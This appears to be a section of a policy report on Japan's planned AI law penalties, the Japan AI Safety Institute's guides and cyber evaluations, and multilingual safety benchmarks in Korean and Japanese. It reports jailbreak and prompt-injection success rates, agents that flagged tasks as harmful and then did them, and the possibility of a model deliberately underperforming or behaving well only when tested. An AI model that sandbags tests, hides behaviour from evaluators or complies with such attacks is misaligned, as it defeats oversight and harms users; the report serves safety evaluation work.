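The promised review of the Act moved quickly. A new ministerial council on AI and digital reform put it on the agenda on 22 October, and the working group that would draft the changes first met on 28 October. The group discussed a draft and heard from six companies on 11 November, then circulated an outline on 18 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a government panel outlined the bill on 27 November. The government had not submitted a bill to the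 Diet by early December.

The November outline, as 春夏冬 describes it, would put five things into law:

- Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures.
- They would have to report serious harm, and answer the government's requests for information.
- The government could recommend safety measures and then order them.
- Companies could face penalties for breaching a reporting duty or an order.
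- J-AISI would have a larger role.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect" because a company would not face them for poor safeguards alone. Officials would first ask for a report or tell the company what to fix, and would penalize it only if it refused. One passage of the outline suggests that ignoring a recommendation would be enough, while another mentions only orders, so the drafters still have to decide whether an order must come first. South Korea's Article 32 already works in much the same way.

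A company would have to comply if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use it to some extent. This would include foreign services. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would probably not face the full duties, because the group thinks the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The outline sets no compute threshold or other measure of capability, although the group had looked at the EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶.

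The outline also covers AI that causes serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly, even if no one misuses it. This would address the alignment problem more directly than Article 16 does. Press accounts differ on how much weight the government gives this risk. Jiji's report mentions only cyberattacks, while IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays the Kyodo news agency, describes loss of control as a threat the amendment is meant to address.

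*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The maximum fine would be about 30 times South Korea's. These figures come from a minor outlet, and the 18 November outline gave no figures, so they could easily change.

Under the amendment, most companies would still have only guidelines and existing laws to follow. The working group wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change. Faisal therefore overstates the change in saying that the amendment "flips" the existing model.

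### Has guidance without penalties worked?

Speed is the easiest advantage to confirm. Japan went from its expert group's first meeting to a law in about ten months, while South Korea took five years. Japan then replaced its Basic Plan within seven months. But much of what it produced was documents, and there is little evidence of how far companies changed their behaviour in response. Drafting binding rules can also be quick, since the working group went from its first meeting to an outline of penalties in a month, although the Diet still has to pass them.

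Supporters of guidance can fairly point out that the review clause worked as intended. The government started with light rules, found that some companies would not answer its questions, and proposed a narrow fix. If it had written penalties in 2025, before the current generation of models, it might have aimed them at the wrong systems. But until an amendment takes effect, the government still has to rely on voluntary cooperation if a developer releases a dangerous model.

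Cooperation has been uneven. Companies did help design the new rules, but they disagreed about what the rules should require. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient", and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and against duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, wanted limits on what companies must disclose. It also feared that rules that didn't cover foreign services would burden only the Japanese companies that complied. A voluntary system is unfair in the same way, because companies that cooperate take on work and expense that the others avoid.

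The investment argument is harder to test. The Cabinet Office admits that the gaps between Japan and faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment widened in 2025, but the Act was fully in force for only four months of that year, so the wider gaps are weak evidence of its effect. Adoption remains uneven in more recent figures. Generative AI use is only 8.9 percent in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4 percent in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

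The AI law had no penalties, so fear of them cannot explain those figures. Other laws may explain part of them. 春夏冬 reports that a government panel, which first met on 24 November, is considering how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is liable when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. Clearer answers to these questions might increase adoption more than keeping the AI Promotion Act free of fines, especially since the proposed fines would not apply to a hospital or a haulage company that only uses AI.

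The strongest argument against a purely voluntary system is that a company can refuse to cooperate, and the government's own working group has largely conceded this point. Japan does have some leverage over foreign developers, despite complaints that it has none. It can already reach them through contracts and ordinary lawsuits, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have Japanese subsidiaries that would find it hard to ignore an order. But a developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a fine almost as easily as it can ignore advice now. Google asked for the same safety standards to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, the outline is aimed at companies that provide AI services, and a foreign developer that only publishes a model's weights may not count as one.

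## What does Japan's AI Safety Institute test, and what limits it?

J-AISI mostly writes guides and builds tools that help companies test their own AI. In October 2026 it also published two evaluations of how well particular models could write code to attack software. It has trouble hiring, and its staff of about 30 work under policies set by twelve ministries and agencies. Money no longer seems to be its main constraint.

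### A definition without loss of control

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a "human-centric" state in which safety and fairness reduce the physical, psychological or economic risks to society from using AI, privacy protection prevents the misuse of personal data, and security guards against weaknesses and attacks. The definition also includes transparency, which lets people verify a system and get appropriate information about it.

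The definition can cover severe harm, since a disaster that killed many people would count as a physical risk. But it does not mention loss of human control or a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. It also concerns risks from the *use* of AI, so it fits a bank's chatbot better than a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory training it.

IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), an AI security newsletter, traces the definition to the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business, and the note on kinds of risk to a British government paper. J-AISI therefore uses a British phrase within a broader Japanese idea of safety. In a task force's full Japanese report from April 2026, J-AISI (2026) called AI safety an umbrella concept that includes conventional security and safety. It listed background problems including hallucinations, discrimination, data leaks, copyright, fraud and cyberattacks.

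Alignment does appear in the slides of a J-AISI benchmark project. 大塚 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, separates safety, which protects the surroundings from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. The slides list alignment under safety as an accidental risk, alongside hallucinations and ethics. This category suits cases like the AI in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. It suits a model that hides its behaviour from testers less well, because such a model is neither an outside attacker nor a machine with a random fault.

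### Many supervisors and a part-time director

The council led by the Cabinet Office sets J-AISI's policy, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to the council. The council's members include the defence ministry, the police, and the ministries of health and agriculture. J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee that assesses individual projects. Five public bodies contribute expertise: IPA and four national research institutes, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics.

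In March 2026 J-AISI's secretariat had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical use. A chart that J-AISI published on 1 July shows three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The new evaluation team is consistent with J-AISI's plan to test more models itself, but the chart alone does not show whether anyone's work has changed.

The director, Akiko Murakami (村上), is also an executive vice president and the group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the J-AISI post as part-time. The Sompo job gives the institute a close link to a large user of AI, but J-AISI wants to resemble Britain's institute, which is a much bigger organisation than a part-time director would normally run.

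J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, gives 31 for April, including people who also hold other posts. Many of the staff are on loan from companies and ministries. The Korean comparison from September also gives 31, perhaps from the same count. No later figure is public.

The staffing targets are much higher. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上 2026), a presentation from 21 May, gives the next target as 60 staff. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi had told two ministers to aim for 200, "on a par with Britain", and to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from the universities. Comparisons with other institutes are rough. In March J-AISI put the American centre at about 60 staff, while the Korean figures from September put it at 34.

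J-AISI's annual report has no section on its budget. Koskinen reports that J-AISI received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the one for fiscal 2025. The Korean comparison, which puts Japan's figure at more than 80 billion won, is consistent with the fiscal 2025 amount. The government adds supplementary budgets during the year, so J-AISI may not receive 8.8 billion yen every year.

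Even so, the money would pay for far more people than J-AISI has. Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs an employer about $60,000 a year. At that rate, 60 staff would cost $3.6 million, or about 6 percent of the 2025 supplement, and 200 would cost $12 million. Experienced AI specialists would cost more, and J-AISI must also pay for computing and outside contractors. Still, the estimate suggests that J-AISI's difficulty is finding people and being allowed to pay them enough.

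### The two guides

J-AISI began developing its approach to testing in 2024 by comparing Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. It found that the two documents defined seven features of trustworthy AI in similar ways, with small differences in how they used the terms in context. J-AISI built its evaluation guide on this comparison and on foreign research, so the guide is partly a Japanese version of ideas that American officials had already organised.

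The guide, which reached version 1.20 in July 2026, gives developers ten things to examine:

- harmful output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness against unexpected input
- data quality
- verifiability

Several of the ten items overlap with alignment. For example, a chatbot that manipulates users fails the second, whether or not its developer intended the manipulation. But none of the ten directly concerns a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The security item includes preventing an attacker from shutting the system down, whereas alignment researchers often worry about a system that prevents its operators from shutting it down.

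The second guide explains who should do red teaming, when to do it, how to plan it and how to act on the results. J-AISI published it in September 2024 and in March 2025 added a worked example, which tests a system that looks up documents and uses them in its answers. The testers describe what could go wrong and how an attacker might cause it, then try the attacks and write reports. Companies can copy the procedure, but 春夏冬 points out that the example involves only text, so attacks through images or sound need separate treatment.

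### One test item in aisev

Companies found it hard to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released aisev, a free test environment, with its own datasets, that anyone can download and modify. It runs its automatic tests with existing open-source software such as Inspect, a tool from Britain's institute. J-AISI concentrated on the parts that come from its own guides.

Suppose a company wants to check a customer-service chatbot for harmful output. It chooses a set of test questions, including one that asks for help with a crime. The software sends each question to the chatbot, and another AI model judges the answers. If the judge accepts 18 of 20 answers, the simplest score is 90 percent.

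The company cannot decide whether to launch the chatbot from that score alone. Two failures in 20 might be tolerable if the chatbot was slightly rude, but not if it explained how to make a weapon. The judge may also be wrong, and a different judge might accept 15 answers or all 20.

A person has to check some items in the prototype. For one item, under verifiability, an employee has to record whether the developer has made a system card, a document that describes a system and its testing. The item encourages good record-keeping, but a company can pass it without changing how its chatbot behaves.

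About ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, tried the software in a task force that began in October 2025. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists their complaints. Staff lacked the confidence to make decisions because there were no clear thresholds. The companies had too few ready-made datasets for different uses, and they wanted several AI judges whose results they could compare. They also wanted better coverage of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and of Japanese concerns such as public morals.

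Legal experts whom the task force interviewed suggested that the results could also serve as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. That would give companies a reason to choose tests they expect to pass, since they run the software themselves and do not have to publish the scores.

The task force thought a company could fail by releasing unsafe AI or by making its AI so cautious that people stop using it. J-AISI's purpose is similar, since Murakami adopts the government's goal of making AI easy to develop and use in Japan in the slides. On this view, a test succeeds if it stops a dangerous system or leads a hospital to adopt a useful one.

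### JAI-Trust, the benchmark project

Through JAI-Trust, J-AISI is trying to supply the missing test material. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a common way so that people can compare systems. 春夏冬 reports that nearly 500 people attended or watched an event about the project on 21 May 2026, where eight subgroups presented their work.

| Subgroup | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Bias | Discriminatory output |
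| Conversation | Harm from talking with AI |
| False information | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Field-specific risks | Risks that depend on where people use the AI |
| Jailbreaks | Attempts to get round a model's safeguards |
| Information leaks | Exposure of training data or users' input |
| Agent models | AI that acts by itself |
| Security | Deliberate attacks on AI systems |

The agent subgroup has the clearest opportunity to produce tests related to alignment. An agent can delete a file or send a message without a person's approval, so a test can record the agent's actions as well as its writing. To reveal misalignment, though, a benchmark would have to include situations in which an agent could finish its task more easily by breaking a rule.

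Murakami presents JAI-Trust as the foundation for J-AISI's future testing. The slides contrast Britain and the United States, where governments build their own ability to evaluate models, with South Korea, Singapore and Canada, which rely more on open-source tools and researchers. In Japan, companies and officials would make the benchmarks together, and the government would gain the ability to use them. Companies know how their products fail in practice, but they also have a stake in how hard the tests are. Publishing the questions would let outsiders check whether the tests are hard enough, but developers could then train their models on them.

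In October 2026 the subgroups were still building the benchmarks.

### The two cyber evaluations

J-AISI's October evaluations tested whether open-weight models could write advanced attack code as well as closed ones. People run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer cannot cut off a user who misuses one.

It used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and some other browsers. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a model submits code to a scoring tool, which runs it in a test environment and records what the code achieved. Results fall into five levels and receive a score from 0 to 16, where 16 means the model could run any code it chose. Each model normally had one try per task, limited to 300 exchanges.

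The first evaluation, published on 2 October, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80, against 5.22 for Opus 4.8. J-AISI concluded that the ability to write advanced attack code had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

By then GLM-5.2 had a successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported on 14 August that Z.ai was holding back the new model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. J-AISI recognised that the gap might not last and published a second evaluation on 30 October.

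At first GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, far below the older model. J-AISI examined the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool. It might have written working code for those tasks, but it had not submitted any. J-AISI then changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether the model received its own earlier reasoning back, and tested both GLM models again.

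| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the top level | Tasks at the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

This reversed the conclusion from four weeks earlier, because an open-weight model now ranked first. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is not perfectly fair, because its score is unchanged from the first evaluation, while both GLM models were tested with the new settings. Those settings raised GLM-5.2's score by only 0.57 points but GLM-5.3's by 7.73. J-AISI could not determine how much each setting contributed.

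Other testers' results make it unlikely that a mistake favoured GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported about 8.70, and the American centre, CAISI, reported about 9.8. CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, which raises scores. A model that succeeds half the time on a task has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

If J-AISI had stopped at its early score of 0.61, officials might have believed that a dangerous model was almost harmless. J-AISI had reason to doubt the score because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at attacks. A tester who receives an unreleased model may have no such reports and would have to find the fault from the logs alone. A model that deliberately did badly in a test could score similarly low, though J-AISI found no sign that GLM-5.3 did so.

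J-AISI warned that a top score does not mean a model can take over someone's computer, because the test ran V8 by itself, without a real browser's other protections. The flaws were already public, and the models may have seen explanations of them during training, so the results do not measure how well a model finds new flaws. J-AISI also warned that a low score does not prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, since an attacker can give it better tools and more attempts.

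J-AISI suggested that companies use such results to help decide which software flaws to fix first. Its proposed method, AI-MEVIS, considers what AI models can do alongside existing information about how serious a flaw is and whether attackers already use it. J-AISI has not tested whether the method improves those decisions.

In July 2026 UK AISI measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This may be more useful for planning than J-AISI's averages, which show which model did better but not how much time defenders have. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Defenders who see what a closed model can do could then expect an open-weight model to match it on such tasks about four months later.

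Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours. At that price, J-AISI could afford to repeat the tests for every major model, but it would need staff who could recognize incorrect results.

### What J-AISI admits, and what critics add

J-AISI's annual report calls it a "virtual organization", because its work is spread across bodies with different computer systems and rules for handling information. If staff at two partner institutes wanted to study a model's dangerous answers together, for instance, they might first have to agree on who could store the answers and where. The report also acknowledges that J-AISI's several layers of governance make quick decisions difficult.

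Pay is another problem. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and J-AISI says that restrictions on civil servants' terms of employment make hiring harder. Borrowing staff from companies partly avoids these problems, but those staff may return to their employers just as they become useful, and some of those employers sell the kinds of AI that J-AISI evaluates.

Koskinen criticises how J-AISI uses the resources it has. Koskinen thinks its guides and other work are generally worthwhile but make little difference to AI safety outcomes, and says many employees are too busy with routine work to consider the bigger picture. J-AISI also has no grant programme, so independent researchers cannot draw on its budget. Koskinen runs one of the groups that need money and acknowledges being an interested party, so there is reason for caution, particularly about the complaint over grants.

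J-AISI's recent work gives some support to the main criticism. It has published a handbook for companies' chief AI officers and another on data quality. Its staff have chaired the committees drafting two Japanese standards on AI. More than 30 organisations have joined a working group on evaluation in particular industries. The group started with healthcare and robotics, and added education and "geo AI" in October 2026. Its concerns about schools include pupils becoming emotionally dependent on AI or letting it do their thinking.

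People who judge an institute by whether it reduces the chance of a catastrophe will find little of value in J-AISI's work, but most of that work is what an AI safety institute should do under J-AISI's own definition. Standards may also affect more companies than a published test would, because customers can require suppliers to meet them. Better guides would not settle the disagreement over J-AISI's work, because it is partly about what J-AISI is for.

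Koskinen also wrote that J-AISI had published no evaluations of frontier models. The post was online by 19 August 2026, before either cyber evaluation, and the October evaluations only partly address this criticism. J-AISI tested Opus 4.8, which came from a frontier developer, but not Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had counted among the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen. The evaluations also covered only cyber risks, and J-AISI has not published comparable results of its own on biological weapons, deception or loss of control.

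J-AISI still has far to go to match Britain's institute, UK AISI. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The testers used versions with the cyber safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. J-AISI has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its October evaluations used models that people could already download or pay to use.

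J-AISI plans to close some of this gap. It wants an environment for evaluating AI as a third party, which it intends to use to study the abuse of frontier models. It also plans to collect reports of AI incidents, extend its guides to agents and robots, and give technical help with investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. It gives deepfakes and copyright infringement as examples of subjects for those investigations.

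Under these plans, J-AISI would test models as well as write guides, but the plans are clearer about misuse than about models that act against their developers' intentions. They also add work for an institute that was still trying to double its staff. The amendment to the AI law outlined in November would add more, because if officials order a developer to make a model safer, someone will have to check whether it has.

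## Does safety training hold up in Korean and Japanese?

Safety training carries over only partly from English to Korean and Japanese. When safety institutes jointly tested two models in early 2025, most answers to plain harmful requests were acceptable in both languages, but attempts to trick the models worked much more often than in English. Newer closed models seem to have narrowed or even reversed the gap in Korean. Recent evidence is scarcer for Japanese.

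### Why a refusal may not survive translation

A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then trains it to prefer some answers to others, including refusals of harmful requests. If most of the examples in the second stage are in English, the model may learn to refuse a harmful request, such as one for help with a burglary, whatever the language, or it may learn to refuse only English sentences that resemble its training examples. Its behavior in English would be the same either way, so testers have to use another language to find out which it learned.

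Researchers have also studied the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with refusing. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares this pattern in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English pattern controlled refusals in all four languages. The Bashkir and Tajik patterns had little effect in any of them, and the model already refused only weakly in those two languages. The model may therefore learn to refuse mainly through English, and a request in another language may not trigger that learned behavior. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports this with evidence that such requests are only weakly connected to a model's English representation of harm.

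Safety training should hold up better in Korean and Japanese than in Tajik, because models see far more text in them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists several studies that treat exposure to a language during pretraining as the main constraint. But *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals carry over best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Neither Korean nor Japanese is related to English. In one example from *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a model answered a Korean request for malicious code unsafely, then refused it after training that targeted the internal pathways its languages share.

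### What a translated test measures

The obvious way to test a model is to translate an English test and compare the scores, but a question can test something different once it is in another language. Suppose the original asks for someone's identity number:

- **English original:** "Could you find out my neighbour's Social Security number?" This measures whether the model protects a stranger's privacy in English.
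- **Literal translation:** 이웃의 사회보장번호를 알아내 줄 수 있나요? (The meaning is the same.) This measures whether the refusal survives a change of language. But South Koreans don't have Social Security numbers, so the model may treat it as a question about the United States.
- **Locally written version:** 옆집 아저씨 주민등록번호 좀 알아봐 주실 수 있을까요? ("Could you possibly look up the resident registration number of the man next door?") This measures whether the model protects the number that Koreans actually use, when the request is polite and roundabout.

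If a model refuses the English question but answers the one written locally, the cause could be the language, the Korean registration number or the polite wording. Asking about the Korean registration number in English would help separate these causes. Testers also need a harmless Korean question, such as how to get a copy of one's own registration record, because a model that refused everything in Korean would otherwise look perfectly safe.

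Honorifics complicate both translating test questions and grading the answers. Korean and Japanese speakers show respect partly through verb endings, so a translator has to choose a level of politeness that the English text doesn't specify. AI graders can misread these levels. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of Korean in-car assistants, AI judges agreed with people about the honorific level only 69 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 94 percent when the researchers added a simple rule that checked word endings.

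Refusals are also less direct. A Korean or Japanese speaker may decline by saying that something "might be a little difficult", which a grader looking for "I cannot" would miss.

Stereotypes and laws also differ between countries. A Korean bias test may need questions about regional prejudice within Korea, which an American test has little reason to include. In the institutes' joint test, Canadian graders found that a question about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense because its copyright had expired in Canada.

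### The joint test in ten languages

The international network of safety institutes ran this test in the months up to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network compared two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, while J-AISI graded the Japanese answers and K-AISI the Korean ones.

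The full test had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, many of which used prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

Human graders accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Acceptance rates in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese and Korean, graders accepted only about half of at least one model's answers to them.

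J-AISI found that prompt injection succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. K-AISI examined 127 cases in which the Korean and English answers differed in content. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29, a split far too uneven to be chance. The testers put the model's instructions and the attacker's text in a single message, so the rates may differ in a real product. This does not explain the gap between languages, because they did the same in English.

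By contrast, one model answered plain questions about private or sensitive information acceptably 91.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 89.6 percent in English, a difference of only one answer on 48 prompts.

The institutes also wanted to know whether an AI judge could replace human graders. It disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language, and on 6.7 percent of Korean ones. J-AISI's figures for 400 Japanese prompts show what went wrong:

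| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the AI judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Answers that only the AI judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge accepted about 90 percent of the first model's answers, while people accepted about 80 percent. The judge often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also passed an answer that explained how to test a named man's hair for DNA and recommended legal advice only at the end.

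The human grades also have weaknesses. J-AISI's graders could see which model had answered and the AI judge's grade. K-AISI's four reviewers sometimes disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. K-AISI recommended using several levels of acceptability instead of a yes or no. In one part of its test, J-AISI found that 62 percent of the outputs were in English although the prompts were in Japanese, so some of the results reported for Japanese describe English answers.

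### Agents in Korean and Japanese

The network's third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted them with simulated tools, such as an email program that didn't actually send messages. An agent could pass by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or finishing a harmless task safely.

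In K-AISI's tests, the stronger agent passed 59.5 percent of the tasks in English and 39.5 percent in Korean. The weaker one passed 24.0 percent in English and 20.4 percent in Korean. Among 239 matched pairs of results, 50 passed only in English and nine only in Korean. The agents more often started tasks without asking for clarification or confirmation when the prompts were in Korean, which K-AISI thought might have lowered the pass rate. Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then did it.

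J-AISI's gap was much smaller:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Stronger agent: English / Japanese | Weaker agent: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 49% / 44% | 33% / 27% |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 66% / 58% | 8% / 13% |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | 25 | 68% / 72% | 28% / 35% |

The stronger agent passed about 56 percent of tasks in English and 52 percent in Japanese, weighted by the number of tasks. Its apparent advantage in Japanese on the last type of task comes from a single task. It is hard to tell whether the agents really behaved worse in Korean than in Japanese, because separate teams translated the tasks and graded the results, and translation errors sometimes made the tools fail.

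A tool failure can also make an agent look safer than it is. Canadian graders found that some agents working in Farsi began a harmful task but lacked the skill to finish it. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents became more capable. This is less likely to matter in Korean or Japanese because models are already fluent in both, but testers still need to distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

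In Japanese, one AI judge was too lenient on malicious requests and too strict on tasks with hidden instructions. It passed the stronger agent on 57.8 percent of malicious requests, compared with 44 percent for people. On tasks with hidden instructions, it passed 28.9 percent, compared with 58 percent for people. These errors would partly cancel out in an overall average.

### Newer Korean benchmarks

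*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how earlier Korean work, such as KoBBQ, adapted an American set of questions about social bias. Newer benchmarks cover more serious harms and are designed to separate the effect of language from that of local context.

K-AISI and the American company Scale AI built the most careful of these tests, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Experts wrote 496 and took the other 739 from an existing English benchmark. Native speakers then translated the tasks without AI tools. The 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions come in four versions, which combine English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. In the Korean setting, for example, the American military site Groom Lake becomes South Korea's Anheung Test Site. Each harmful prompt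 also has a harmless counterpart.

A panel of AI judges checks each answer against a list of harmful details, which count for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how dangerous they are:

risk score = 100 × (points for harmful details in the answer) ÷ (all points on the list)

A safe refusal scores zero. If a list has three details worth 1, 2 and 3 points, an English answer that reveals the first two would score 50 (100 × 3/6), and a Korean answer that reveals only the first would score about 17. The effect of language is the difference of about 33 points. The full benchmark averages scores over all tasks before comparing languages.

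Lee and colleagues found that the frontier and Korean models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, consistently gave less harmful answers in Korean, contrary to their expectation that Korean settings would get past safeguards designed for the West. This was partly because the attacks worked less well in Korean. When the researchers removed disguises such as role-play and made the same requests directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. A model can therefore score better in Korean because the attacks are weaker, even if it is no better at recognising harm.

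*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Korea University and the telecoms company KT, found the opposite effect with prompts that combine text and images. Of its 14,135 test items, 1,650 adapt general risks from an English benchmark, and the rest start from Korean social issues and historical events. One example is the false claim that North Korea was behind the May 18 Democratic Uprising. On the adapted benchmark, attacks succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with the original English prompts and 38.2 percent with Korean versions adapted to local culture. In a separate comparison on one model, cultural adaptation raised the success rate only 2.7 points above that of a literal translation, so much of the rise may come from the change of language.

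On the Korean-specific items, the 12 models varied widely. These are five of them:

| Model | Successful attacks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X THINK (Korean) | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light (Korean) | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.6% | 13.3% |

A Korean model did best, but another Korean model was among the worst, so local training data alone does not make a model safe. Kim and colleagues also found that models with low attack success rates tended to refuse harmless questions too often. How a question was presented mattered even more than the choice of model. Gemma 27B gave harmful answers 13.4 percent of the time when asked plainly and 74.2 percent of the time when an attacker presented the request as a program to run.

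These scores depend on AI judges, which agreed with people on 81.3 percent of 300 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.626. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, that is (0.813 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 63 percent of the possible improvement over chance. This agreement is high enough to separate HyperCLOVA from Gemma, but not to rank models a few points apart.

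The two benchmarks give conflicting results partly because they test different things. Lee and colleagues kept the harmful intent fixed and changed the names, while Kim and colleagues added images and harms specific to Korea. A model may recognise a Korean weapons question because it resembles an English one, but lack the background on the May 18 uprising needed to detect a slander about it. KT's results for its own model are consistent with this. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the model resisted more than 30 types of attack well but needed improvement on political orientation and ethical judgement.

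### Newer Japanese benchmarks

The Japanese benchmarks are more specialised, apart from *AnswerCarefully* (2025), which covers a broad range of harms using categories from an English dataset. Training a Japanese model, LLM-jp-13B, on the dataset significantly reduced its rate of harmful answers without making it less useful for ordinary questions. *AnswerCarefully* also tested 12 models in use in Japan and found significant differences between them. The joint exercise in ten languages borrowed some of the questions in *AnswerCarefully*.

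*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests whether models keep refusing unethical medical requests over a whole conversation. It contains 2,345 conversations selected from 54,180, which were generated from 1,935 requests using seven strategies for overcoming a model's refusals. A request was kept only if at least two models refused it, and refusals were detected by searching for Japanese phrases such as "I cannot answer". This filter excludes requests that most models already answer, which may be the most dangerous ones, and the phrase search can miss indirect refusals.

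Other researchers have focused on bias. *JUBAKU* (2026) compares nine models on hostile prompts about Japanese stereotypes and on three bias tests adapted from English. A follow-up, *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2026), has only 216 items but examines how models explain people's behaviour. A model might blame a delayed train when an insider is late but laziness when an outsider is. The conclusion that the person was late is the same in both cases, so a test that checked only the conclusion would miss the bias. The benchmark separated models more clearly than existing ones did.

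### Alignment research or cultural adaptation?

Testing safety training in different languages can be considered alignment research because it shows whether the training generalises. A developer who trains a model not to help with weapons wants it to refuse in every language. If it helps in Korean, it has learned something other than what the developer intended, and a more capable model could fail in the same way in any situation its training did not cover. Language is convenient for studying this problem because researchers can change it while keeping the request the same. Behaviour other than refusals also varies by language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research by Anthropic in which Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi but more inclined to challenge users in English and Russian.

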